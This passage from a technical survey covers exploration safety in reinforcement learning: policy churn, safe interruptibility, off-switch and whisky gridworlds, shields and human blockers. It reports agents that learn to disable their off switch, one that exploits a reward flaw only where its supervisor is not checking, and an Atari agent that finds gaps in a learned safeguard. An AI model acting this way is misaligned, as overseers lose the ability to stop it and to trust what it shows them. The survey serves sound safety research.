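Part of DQN's exploration may come from its own unstable estimates. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes during training by comparing the network before and after a single update, on states from the replay memory. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN, which trained on 32 transitions at a time, and in about 6% for R2D2, which trained on 2,560. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in the average state would change a million times over ten million updates.

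Each update changes the greedy action in far more states than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Most of the changes don't seem to improve the policy. On Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the score had stopped improving.

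To test whether churn helps exploration, the researchers trained Double DQN in four ways. In two of them, the agent chose actions with its current network, which changed every 16 frames. In the other two, it used the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames and so removed most of the churn from its behaviour:

| | Acts with current network | Acts with target network |
|---|---|---|
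| ε = 0.01 | normal performance | sometimes worse |
| ε = 0 | good on many games | collapse on most games |

The collapse in the last cell is the strongest evidence that churn helps the agent explore. Without random actions, the agent could learn while its greedy policy kept changing, but usually not when that policy stayed fixed for long periods. The 120,000-frame delay in using new knowledge is unlikely to explain the collapse, since it is a tiny part of training. Copying the current network into a separate acting network every 1,000 updates or so preserved most of the benefit, so DQN produces much more churn than it needs for exploration.

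The Double DQN runs used the usual decaying ε for the first 2% of training and set it to zero only afterwards. They therefore show that churn can replace random actions later in training on many games, but not that it is enough from the start. The R2D2 runs had no such initial schedule.

Churn also explores differently from epsilon-greedy. The greedy action is most likely to change between actions with similar values, so churn should mostly lead the agent to try actions that already look reasonable. This helps when a poor action would end the game, but not when the agent has to try something it strongly undervalues. Churn would not solve the chain of 20 choices efficiently either. Before the first reward, even if every update produced a completely new set of greedy actions, each set would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 choices right.

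Churn appears to come mainly from noisy updates to a network in which every weight can affect many states. It stayed high when Schaul and colleagues trained on data from a fixed policy, and even when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear function.

The same process can also harm learning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes a cycle in which unintended changes in values alter the policy, and the altered policy biases later value updates. Reducing churn may therefore make learning more accurate but remove some of the exploration.

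## Exploration mistakes and interruptions: proofs and gridworld tests

An exploration rule affects which mistakes an agent makes as well as which rewards it finds. DQN's targets leave out most of those mistakes because r + γ max Q is calculated as if the agent will act greedily from the next state onwards. The chance of a random action there doesn't lower the estimate, so DQN's values are a poor guide to the agent's risk while exploring. But the same property is useful when a person needs to override the agent's actions, because in principle they can do so without teaching it to avoid the override.

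### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the risk with a grid that is 4 squares high and 12 wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right one. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of -1, except that stepping into the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 learns this path, while Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. While both agents keep exploring, Sarsa earns more per episode because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off the cliff.

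With four actions, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. On the edge path there are 11 decisions at which one such action causes a fall: moving right from the start, and moving down from each of the ten squares above the cliff. Ignoring detours, this gives:

```
chance of a fall per attempt = 1 − 0.975^11 = 0.24
```

After a fall the agent tries again from the start, so it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average, at a cost of 32 points. A path one row higher takes only two more moves. Apart from the start square, it takes at least two wrong moves to fall from there. Rough estimates for the two paths are:

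| Path | Total reward without exploration | Chance of a fall per attempt, ε = 0.1 | Average total reward, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | 24% | about −48 |
| One row higher | −15 | 3% | about −21 |

Q-learning's estimate for the start square, −13, is exactly what the agent would earn if it stopped exploring, but it is about 35 points too high as a forecast of the agent's return during training. Anyone judging the agent's safety during training from its values would see no sign of the falls.

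If ε falls to zero slowly enough, both methods end up on the edge path. On this grid, an exploring agent does better on that path only when ε is below about 0.008, much lower than the original DQN's final value of 0.1.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa with ε = 0.3. On Sutton and Barto's grid, that rate would raise the chance of a fall on the edge path to 58%. The paper also notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with exploration and then evaluate the greedy policy. This evaluation would give the edge path a perfect score and leave out every fall during training.

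### Values that include exploration

In the workshop example, the values with and without exploration ranked the actions in the same order. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* gives an example in which the order changes. From the starting state, going up leads to a state where exploring is very dangerous:

| Learner | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |
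| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 |

At 10% exploration, going up is still slightly better. At 20%, the agent should go right.

An agent doesn't have to learn on-policy to take exploration into account. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) evaluates a policy π as if a fixed exploratory policy π_0 took over with probability α at every step:

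```
policy evaluated = (1 − α) π + α π_0
```

The agent's exploration rate, ε, can differ from α. The researchers tested this on a version of the cliff grid with a narrow passage between its two sides. Setting both rates to 0.1 worked badly because the agent needed more exploration to get through the passage, so they raised ε. An agent can therefore explore a lot while learning values for a future in which it explores less.

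DQN could do the same with its replay memory. If its target used an average over an epsilon-greedy policy instead of the maximum, as in the earlier target of 3.871, the values would reflect one-step mistakes. The agent would still have to fall a few times to learn where the cliff is.

### Interrupting a robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a case where ignoring what happens to later actions is useful. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. Half of its outdoor attempts therefore earn nothing, so their average reward drops to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that learns from this will stay inside, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

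Deleting the interrupted episodes from the data is not a safe fix, because it can introduce a bias of its own. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour:

```
executed policy(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)
```

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. I(s) is the designers' rule for when to interrupt, and θ limits how reliably the interruption takes effect. The product θ I(s) is the chance that the agent switches to π_INT once someone has pressed a stop button, not the chance that someone presses it.

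Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite continued interruptions, its own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task, so that it eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again. For every interruption rule and every π_INT, this must hold under some schedule on which θ rises to 1.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa avoids them

Suppose an inspector visits the workshop on half of the days when the machine is in good condition and forces a repair. The inspector never bothers with a worn machine. With exploration faded out, the two methods give these values for a worn machine:

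| Action on a worn machine | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 27 | 15 |
| Repair | 30 | 14 |

The inspector doesn't change the values that Q-learning learns. On an inspection day, the agent records a repair, a reward of −2 and a good machine, which accurately shows what a repair does. When the agent estimates the value of repairing a worn machine, it uses the value of the best action for a good machine, which is 40, however often the inspector prevents that action.

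Sarsa's update uses the next action the agent actually takes, which is often the forced repair. A good machine is then worth only 20 on average, so repairing a worn one is worth −2 + 0.8 × 20 = 14. Running the worn machine forever is worth 15, so the Sarsa agent leaves it in the worn state, in which no inspector will interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a similar two-state example to prove that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible. One route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 when the agent is interrupted at least half the time. The other is worth 1.8 and avoids interruptions. Sarsa chooses the second route and so stays 0.2 below the optimum.

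Safe-Sarsa changes Sarsa's update slightly, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption forced. With this change, Sarsa is provably safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes the conditions of the tabular convergence theorem, including a finite table. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and that its exploration decreases toward zero but never stops.

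Interruptions must not stop the agent from trying every action in every state infinitely often. An inspector who forced a repair on every good machine would prevent the agent from ever learning what running one is worth. This is why θ may reach 1 only in the limit. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is:

```
ε = c / log t        θ = 1 − c' / log t
```

The constants c and c' can be at most 1. With c' = 1, the agent would ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. A smaller c' makes the stop button more reliable but leaves less exploration in the states where people use it. Another permitted schedule depends on the number of visits to a state, and under it the agent can obey 99% of stop signals after 10,000 visits.

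This is awkward for an emergency stop, which should work the first time. A designer can make the stop fully reliable from the start, but then the agent may never learn about situations past the point of interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the convergence guarantee.

The definition also doesn't suit every kind of interruption. If a robot shuts down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, its owner may want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will occur won't prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

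The theorem does not cover interruptions that end the episode, because ending it removes all later rewards from Q-learning's target. Richard Möhn tested such interruptions by training Q-learning and a version of Sarsa to balance a pole on a cart, and ending the episode whenever the cart moved too far to the right. The average cart position shifted left for both methods, from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning and from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, partly because the distributions of positions took so long to settle.

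### Gridworld tests with deep networks

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether deep agents behave as this theory predicts. They compared Rainbow, without its usual multi-step returns, and A2C, an on-policy method that learns a policy directly. Both used small networks and trained for a million steps per task. They ran 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter, so the results look somewhat better than they would with every run included. In each grid, the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

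In the off-switch grid, the direct path crosses a tile that stops the agent in half of all episodes. A stopped agent stays there until the 100-step limit and ends with a total reward of about −100. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button first, which takes four extra moves. Pressing the button therefore maximises reward, but the designers want an agent that doesn't interfere with its off switch.

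A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicts. But to get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it stored the move actually made, not the one the agent chose. When the agent chose "left" and the interruption changed it to "up", Rainbow stored "up" in its memory.

The whisky-and-gold grid tests the opposite case, where the agent should account for changes to its actions. A flask of whisky on the direct path is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. The agent then takes its greedy action only 32.5% of the time and has difficulty reaching the gold.

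Rainbow drank the whisky. Its Q-learning target is calculated as if the agent will act greedily after the drink, and a greedy agent would get both the 5 points and the gold by the shortest path. With Sarsa's target instead, the agent learned to walk around the whisky. A2C wasn't tested on this grid because it doesn't use epsilon-greedy exploration.

In the island grid, the agent must reach a goal without entering the water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. The agent receives its distance from the water as extra information and should stay out of it even during training. Rainbow and A2C each entered the water more than 100 times while learning to reach the goal, so A2C's on-policy learning didn't prevent this. Sarsa also learns caution on the cliff by falling, so that caution can't protect an agent from its first mistakes.

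Another gridworld test showed that an agent can learn to depend on its exploration. In one room, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to keep walking into a wall until a random move took it left or right, which made its choice hard to predict. This worked reasonably well at first, but poorly once ε fell close to 0.01.

### The update matters more than the label

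Leike and colleagues attributed the differences to on-policy and off-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that these labels don't predict how an agent responds.

They extend the Markov decision process with a rule that turns the agent's policy into the action it executes:

```
P_A(a | π, s) = probability of executing action a in state s, given policy π
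```

The rule can represent a human override, a damaged motor or the effect of the whisky. It can also depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent before letting it act.

An agent can avoid such changes in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also adapt the policy itself so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. The learning method determines which of these the agent has an incentive to do:

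| Method | What it learns from | Avoids states with harmful modifications | Adapts its policy to prevent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest next action value | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from the agent's own policy | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action actually executed | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole policies | yes | yes |

Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe-Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that receive the most reward. Langlois and Everitt classify all three methods as on-policy, but each responds differently, and one responds the same way as Q-learning.

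Virtual Sarsa is arguably no longer on-policy once someone overrides its actions, since it then evaluates a policy other than the one producing its data. That would explain why it behaves like Q-learning, but not why Empirical Sarsa differs from evolution strategies, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction still isn't enough to explain how these algorithms behave.

The tabular convergence results are broader than those from 2016. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified task under any such rule, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Epsilon-greedy exploration alone no longer ensures that every action is executed infinitely often, because the rule may block exploratory actions. For Empirical Sarsa, a stable solution may not exist.

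### An agent that deceives its supervisor

Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the four methods don't all behave alike. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and a 10% chance of ending up in the other one guarantees some experience of both. In each, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
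| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each method led to the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
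| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A fully honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8.

Q-learning tries to exploit the flaw even under supervision, and the supervisor stops it nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor when choosing where to work, so it goes where there is no supervision. Evolution strategies find a policy that exploits the flaw in reality but not in the simulation.

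Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. This advantage depends on the supervisor catching the exploit. If the supervisor missed it, the Q-learning agent would still exploit the flaw.

They also repeated the off-switch test and ran the whisky test on a smaller grid, with 15 runs per method in each. After 100 million steps, the results were:

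| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No method did what the designers wanted in both tests. An agent that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone but fails to protect itself from damage, while an agent that takes the changes into account protects itself but also disables the switch. Virtual Sarsa's result was less steady than it appears in the table, because its probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think this rise was probably instability caused by a fixed learning rate.

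### Which action the agent stores

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action the agent stores. In the off-switch grid, the agent should store the action it executed. In the whisky grid, it should store the action it chose before the whisky changed it, so that Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask.

In the inspector example, if the agent chooses to run the good machine but the inspector forces a repair, storing "run" rather than "repair" makes running appear to fail half the time. Q-learning's values for a worn machine then become 15 for running and 14 for repairing, the same as Sarsa's, so it would also learn to avoid the inspector, even though its target still uses the maximum.

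This solution requires someone to decide in advance which changes the agent should ignore. It also works only if the change depends on just the current state and the agent's choice there. The supervisor in the simulation task examines how the policy behaves in other states, so recording a different action can't turn that supervision into an ordinary state transition.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses causal diagrams to describe the same kind of problem, and notes that ignoring how the overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent. Q-learning's indifference therefore comes from a false assumption in its update, and reduces the agent's reward. The indifference is not a goal of the agent, and a change to the algorithm that improves reward could remove it.

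### Longer returns and larger networks

Many DQN-type agents use n-step returns, which weaken the indifference. Leike and colleagues used one-step targets because Rainbow with its standard setting, n = 3, quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes two later actions that the agent actually took, so the estimate includes part of the reward lost by acting drunk. The Rainbow agent that ignored the off switch also used one-step targets, so it wasn't the standard version.

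In the off-switch test, a rough calculation suggests that an agent with three-step targets would probably still leave the button alone, but one with ten-step targets might learn to press it. An agent stopped on the interruption tile stays there and loses 1 point on each of the n − 1 steps left in an n-step target. Since the agent is stopped half the time, the target can undervalue the direct path by up to (n − 1)/2 points, ignoring discounting. That is 1 point for n = 3 and 4.5 points for n = 10, compared with the 4 points the agent loses by detouring to the button.

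Methods that cut off a return at the first non-greedy action avoid most of this bias, as long as they compare the executed action with the greedy one. Stream-Q does this when it resets its trace. PQN's returns are uncorrected, so they would include some of the effects of an interruption.

Even with one-step targets, the tabular guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each state, and because the network shares weights across states, this can change the values it learns. The off-switch test was a mild test of this problem, because half of the episodes continued past the tile and supplied data about the rest of the path. If a reliable stop button halted the agent nearly every time, the network would have to extrapolate the values beyond that point, as it does for unfamiliar actions in a fixed dataset.

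Deep reinforcement learning agents can learn well when a safety check replaces some of their actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) found this with five algorithms on two simulated control tasks, and performance improved further when agents received a penalty each time the check stepped in. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid triggering the check, rather than leaving it indifferent. That is sensible if the agent can avoid triggering the check only by acting safely, but risky if it can also disable the check or feed it false information.

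### When other agents also learn

Even in tabular Q-learning, a second learner can break the guarantee. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, the passenger in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when the car behind is too close, for fear of a collision. The rear car can therefore learn to follow closely, which stops Adam from braking even when the road is icy.

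Q-learning's update doesn't depend on interruptions once we know what every agent did. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this makes the agents safely interruptible if each one observes everyone's actions, learns values for combinations of actions, and keeps exploring. If each agent learns only about its own actions, the others' interruptions look like part of the environment. For such agents, they restore the guarantee by removing interrupted steps from the data, which requires every agent to detect when any of them has been interrupted.

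### Language-model agents in the same grids

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) used versions of the same grids to test language models, which plan their moves in text instead of learning action values. A model planned whole episodes and used the results to write rules for its next attempts. The test had three rounds of three episodes, with three random seeds.

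When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the rewards, it took the longer route, which crosses the off-switch button, but learned to avoid the whisky, as Empirical Sarsa did. With a fixed prompt and no chance to reflect, the model drank the whisky and also pressed the button, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to press the button from interruptions.

Gallego then added a warning that flagged dangerous steps without giving a reason. Claude stopped using the button and took the direct path in all three seeds. Results for Gemini 3 Flash in the off-switch grid were less clear, because its returns were low and varied widely with or without warnings. The warning appeared whenever the agent stepped on the button, so its designer already had to know that pressing the button was wrong. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous step is still easier than writing a full set of safety rules in advance.

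## Keeping exploration safe in practice: shields, simulators and logged data

DQN has no built-in protection against dangerous actions, because epsilon-greedy exploration ignores the value estimates when it picks a random action. With 18 actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 180 decisions, or once every 12 seconds at 15 decisions a second.

The greedy policy isn't safe at first either. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent without prior knowledge won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Protection therefore has to come from outside the algorithm. Designers can filter the agent's actions, move exploration into a simulator, restrict how the agent explores, or train it only on existing records.

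### Computing which actions are safe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter, called a shield, that blocks any action that could lead to breaking a safety rule. An algorithm computes the shield before training from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in a formal language that can express requirements such as "the tank must never overflow". The model lists what could happen after each action but not how likely it is.

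One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it at 3 litres could leave the tank empty, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

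The algorithm finds these limits by treating the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows. The tank game has 602 states. The algorithm identifies every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, then permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. With DQN, the same restriction should apply to the maximum in the learning target:

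```
y = r + γ max Q(s', a'; θ⁻)     over the actions a' that the shield allows in s'
```

Otherwise the target could include the value of a blocked action, which the agent never gets to try and so can't correct.

A post-posed shield instead lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can then update the value of the blocked action with either a penalty or the replacement's reward. If it uses the replacement's reward, it may learn to prefer an unsafe action, because the shield always replaces that action with a safe one. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training.

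The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning still applies with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form a Markov decision process. This holds only if the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield's way of choosing replacement actions does not change over time.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two DQN agents. The first used softmax exploration to learn to steer a simulated car around a block. Its shield took two seconds to compute and relied only on information about which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

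The second agent played Seaquest, a submarine game. Its shield made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. Neither rule covered enemies, so the shield did not prevent collisions with them.

The main drawback, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The shielded system as a whole is therefore no longer model-free, although the Q-network still is. The shield's guarantee also depends on the model being right. If the tank's outflow could reach 2 litres per second, a tank holding 4 litres when the valve closed could be empty two seconds later. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the emulator, while the agent received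 only the screen image. A robot would need sensors that measure such quantities reliably.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from the test environment with a single command. In one test grid, the agent can slip into lava, so the shield uses the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and the user sets a threshold. The tests compare shielded and unshielded training with PPO, not DQN. The tool can generate the model automatically because the grid, unlike a road or a factory, is a program with known rules.

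### Looking a few steps ahead

Most Atari games are too complicated to model by hand, but the emulator can serve as a model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built a shield that uses the emulator to look ahead (*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, 2021).

They first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and checked seven trained agents, among them DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, from 30 starting positions per game. Only 72 of the 301 agent-property pairs had no violations, and all seven agents violated 24 of the properties. In Assault, every agent sometimes let its gun overheat, which it could have avoided by not firing. Agents with higher scores were generally safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between reward and safe runs. But some properties were very demanding, such as scoring a strike with every ball in Bowling, so a violation doesn't always mean dangerous play.

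The shield checks each decision before the agent acts:

1. It simulates the agent's own policy for a fixed number of steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent takes its preferred action.
2. Otherwise, it searches other sequences of actions and picks the agent's most preferred action that starts a safe one.
3. If every sequence is unsafe, the agent takes its original action.

Choosing among 18 actions at each of five steps gives about 1.9 million possible sequences, but the search usually ends quickly because a safe path is easy to find from most states.

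With a five-step shield, DQN satisfied all of the "shallow" properties, those for which a safe strategy always exists from at most ten frames before a violation. It still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run. Missing all the pins in Bowling, for instance, results from a throw made hundreds of frames earlier, and the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the search. The water-tank shield avoids this limit because it covers the whole future, though only in a much simpler model.

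Giacobbe and colleagues shielded only agents that had finished training. An exploring agent would probably choose unsafe actions more often and so need the full search more often. Their results show that a short search can fix simple mistakes, but they don't show how well it would protect an agent that is still acting at random.

### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

When nobody can write down the safety rule, a person can enforce it by watching the agent. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

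Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the results were:

| Game | Agent | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | Agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | A3C | Agent loses a life on level 1 | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

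A3C is an on-policy method closely related to A2C. The Space Invaders result is the most relevant to DQN, because that agent began with ε = 1 and lowered it to 0.01. Blocking prevented every catastrophe even while the agent acted at random.

Penalties alone didn't work as well. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. To find out why, they measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker then prevented:

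| Action choice | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the policy | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became rare only when learning stopped, which suggests that further training kept erasing what the agent had learned about the danger. DQN's replay memory might delay such forgetting, but an agent that avoids a catastrophe for long enough loses all its examples of it. DQN's reward clipping also weakens penalties by capping them at 1, so a few ordinary points can outweigh the penalty for a catastrophe.

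In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of level 1. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The Blocker presumably failed there because the position looked unlike the rest of the game. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. When an unsafe action earns an agent more reward, its exploration is therefore also, in effect, a search for gaps in the safeguard.

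Human time limits this method even more. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as:

```
human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed
```

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The ratio was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that already avoided most of them might attempt one in 100,000 decisions, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days. The chosen catastrophes were also easy to prevent, since a single action at the last moment was enough, whereas a speeding car may need to brake much earlier.

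Off-policy learning lets an agent learn from such takeovers. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations. The safe policy's transitions then go into a Double DQN's replay memory.

Robotics researchers are now trying to automate more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control to the robot's policy. A person can still take over as a last resort. The Road Runner failure is a good reason to keep that option, because a learned supervisor can also have gaps in its training.

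### Exploring in a simulator

Exploration in a simulator is harmless, but the resulting policy must also work in the real world. The best-known test of this with a descendant of DQN used the stratospheric balloons of Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from them. The controller could only raise or lower a balloon, so it had to find a height where the wind would carry the balloon towards its target or keep it nearby.

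Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer, describes the project in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The controller used distributional Q-learning, as QR-DQN does, and trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In the air, the system only had to run the trained network, inside a separate safety layer.

In July 2019, Loon flew two balloons near each other over Peru, one with a learned controller and one with its conventional controller. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target more often than the conventional one and used less power. Loon then put it into normal operation before closing in 2021.

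The flights show that a policy can transfer from simulation to a long real task with uncertain winds. They are weaker evidence that the policy itself is safe, because the network always flew with its safety layer, and the published comparison measures distance and power but not how often that layer intervened. Balloons also move slowly, so there is more time to correct a mistake than there would be with a car or a walking robot.

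*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presents a public simulator for the same task. The simulator generates winds with a model trained on historical data and adds noise to make them more realistic. It includes Loon's learned controller, the conventional controller and several DQN-type agents. Some learned strategies exploit details of the physics. For example, agents descend in the afternoon to store energy, which saves battery power at night. Such a strategy works on a real balloon only if the simulator models those details correctly.

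A newer example is the 2026 mobile-network DQN by Majhi and colleagues, mentioned earlier. It explored only in simulation, where trial and error couldn't disrupt anyone's calls. The evidence for its performance also comes from simulation, so it doesn't show how well the agent would work on a real network.

### Exploring within limits on real robots

Simulating contact between a gripper and an unfamiliar object is hard, so some researchers let real robots explore in restricted ways. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to pick up objects using camera images. It adapts Q-learning to continuous movements. Since it can't compare every possible movement, it samples 64, fits a bell curve to the best six and samples 64 more from that curve. It then uses the best movement found where DQN would take the maximum over all actions.

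Seven robots made about 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot hours. Completely random movements would almost never have picked anything up, so the researchers started with a simple script. It chose a random point above the table, lowered the open gripper, closed it and raised it again, which worked 15% to 30% of the time. (An appendix states that the real robots used an earlier grasping model for this stage. In simulation, both starting points led to the same final performance.)

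Once the learned policy succeeded on half of its attempts, it took over the data collection, with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.2. The random actions followed a chosen distribution, in which 75% moved or turned the gripper, 17% opened or closed it, and 8% ended the attempt. Hard limits on where the arm could go prevented it from hitting its surroundings, but sometimes also kept it from reaching objects that had rolled into the corners.

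Cautious data collection has another cost. In simulation, the researchers trained policies on fixed datasets from the script and from a weak learned policy, both of which succeeded about 30% of the time:

| Transitions from the script | Transitions from the weak learned policy | Grasp success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 300,000 | 37% |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | 86% |
| 200,000 | 260,000 | 94% |

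The script nearly always moved down and then up, so its data contained few examples of anything else, which makes extrapolation error more likely. The weak policy's mistakes provided the missing examples.

Training on the 580,000 recorded attempts alone gave the real robots 87% success with new objects. Another 28,000 attempts, collected with the latest policy while training continued, raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts quickly corrected over-optimistic estimates. If so, the robots had to act on those estimates and fail before the last part of the improvement was possible.

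These grasping success rates don't measure safety. Exploring at ε = 0.2 was acceptable because a failed grasp does almost no harm and the workspace limits prevented the worst accidents. The experiment doesn't show that the same rate would be acceptable for a robot working next to people.

### Learning from hospital records

In medicine, even a small amount of random exploration can be unacceptable, so researchers train policies on decisions that doctors have already made. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study). Septic shock is a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by an infection. Patients usually receive norepinephrine first, but doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin.

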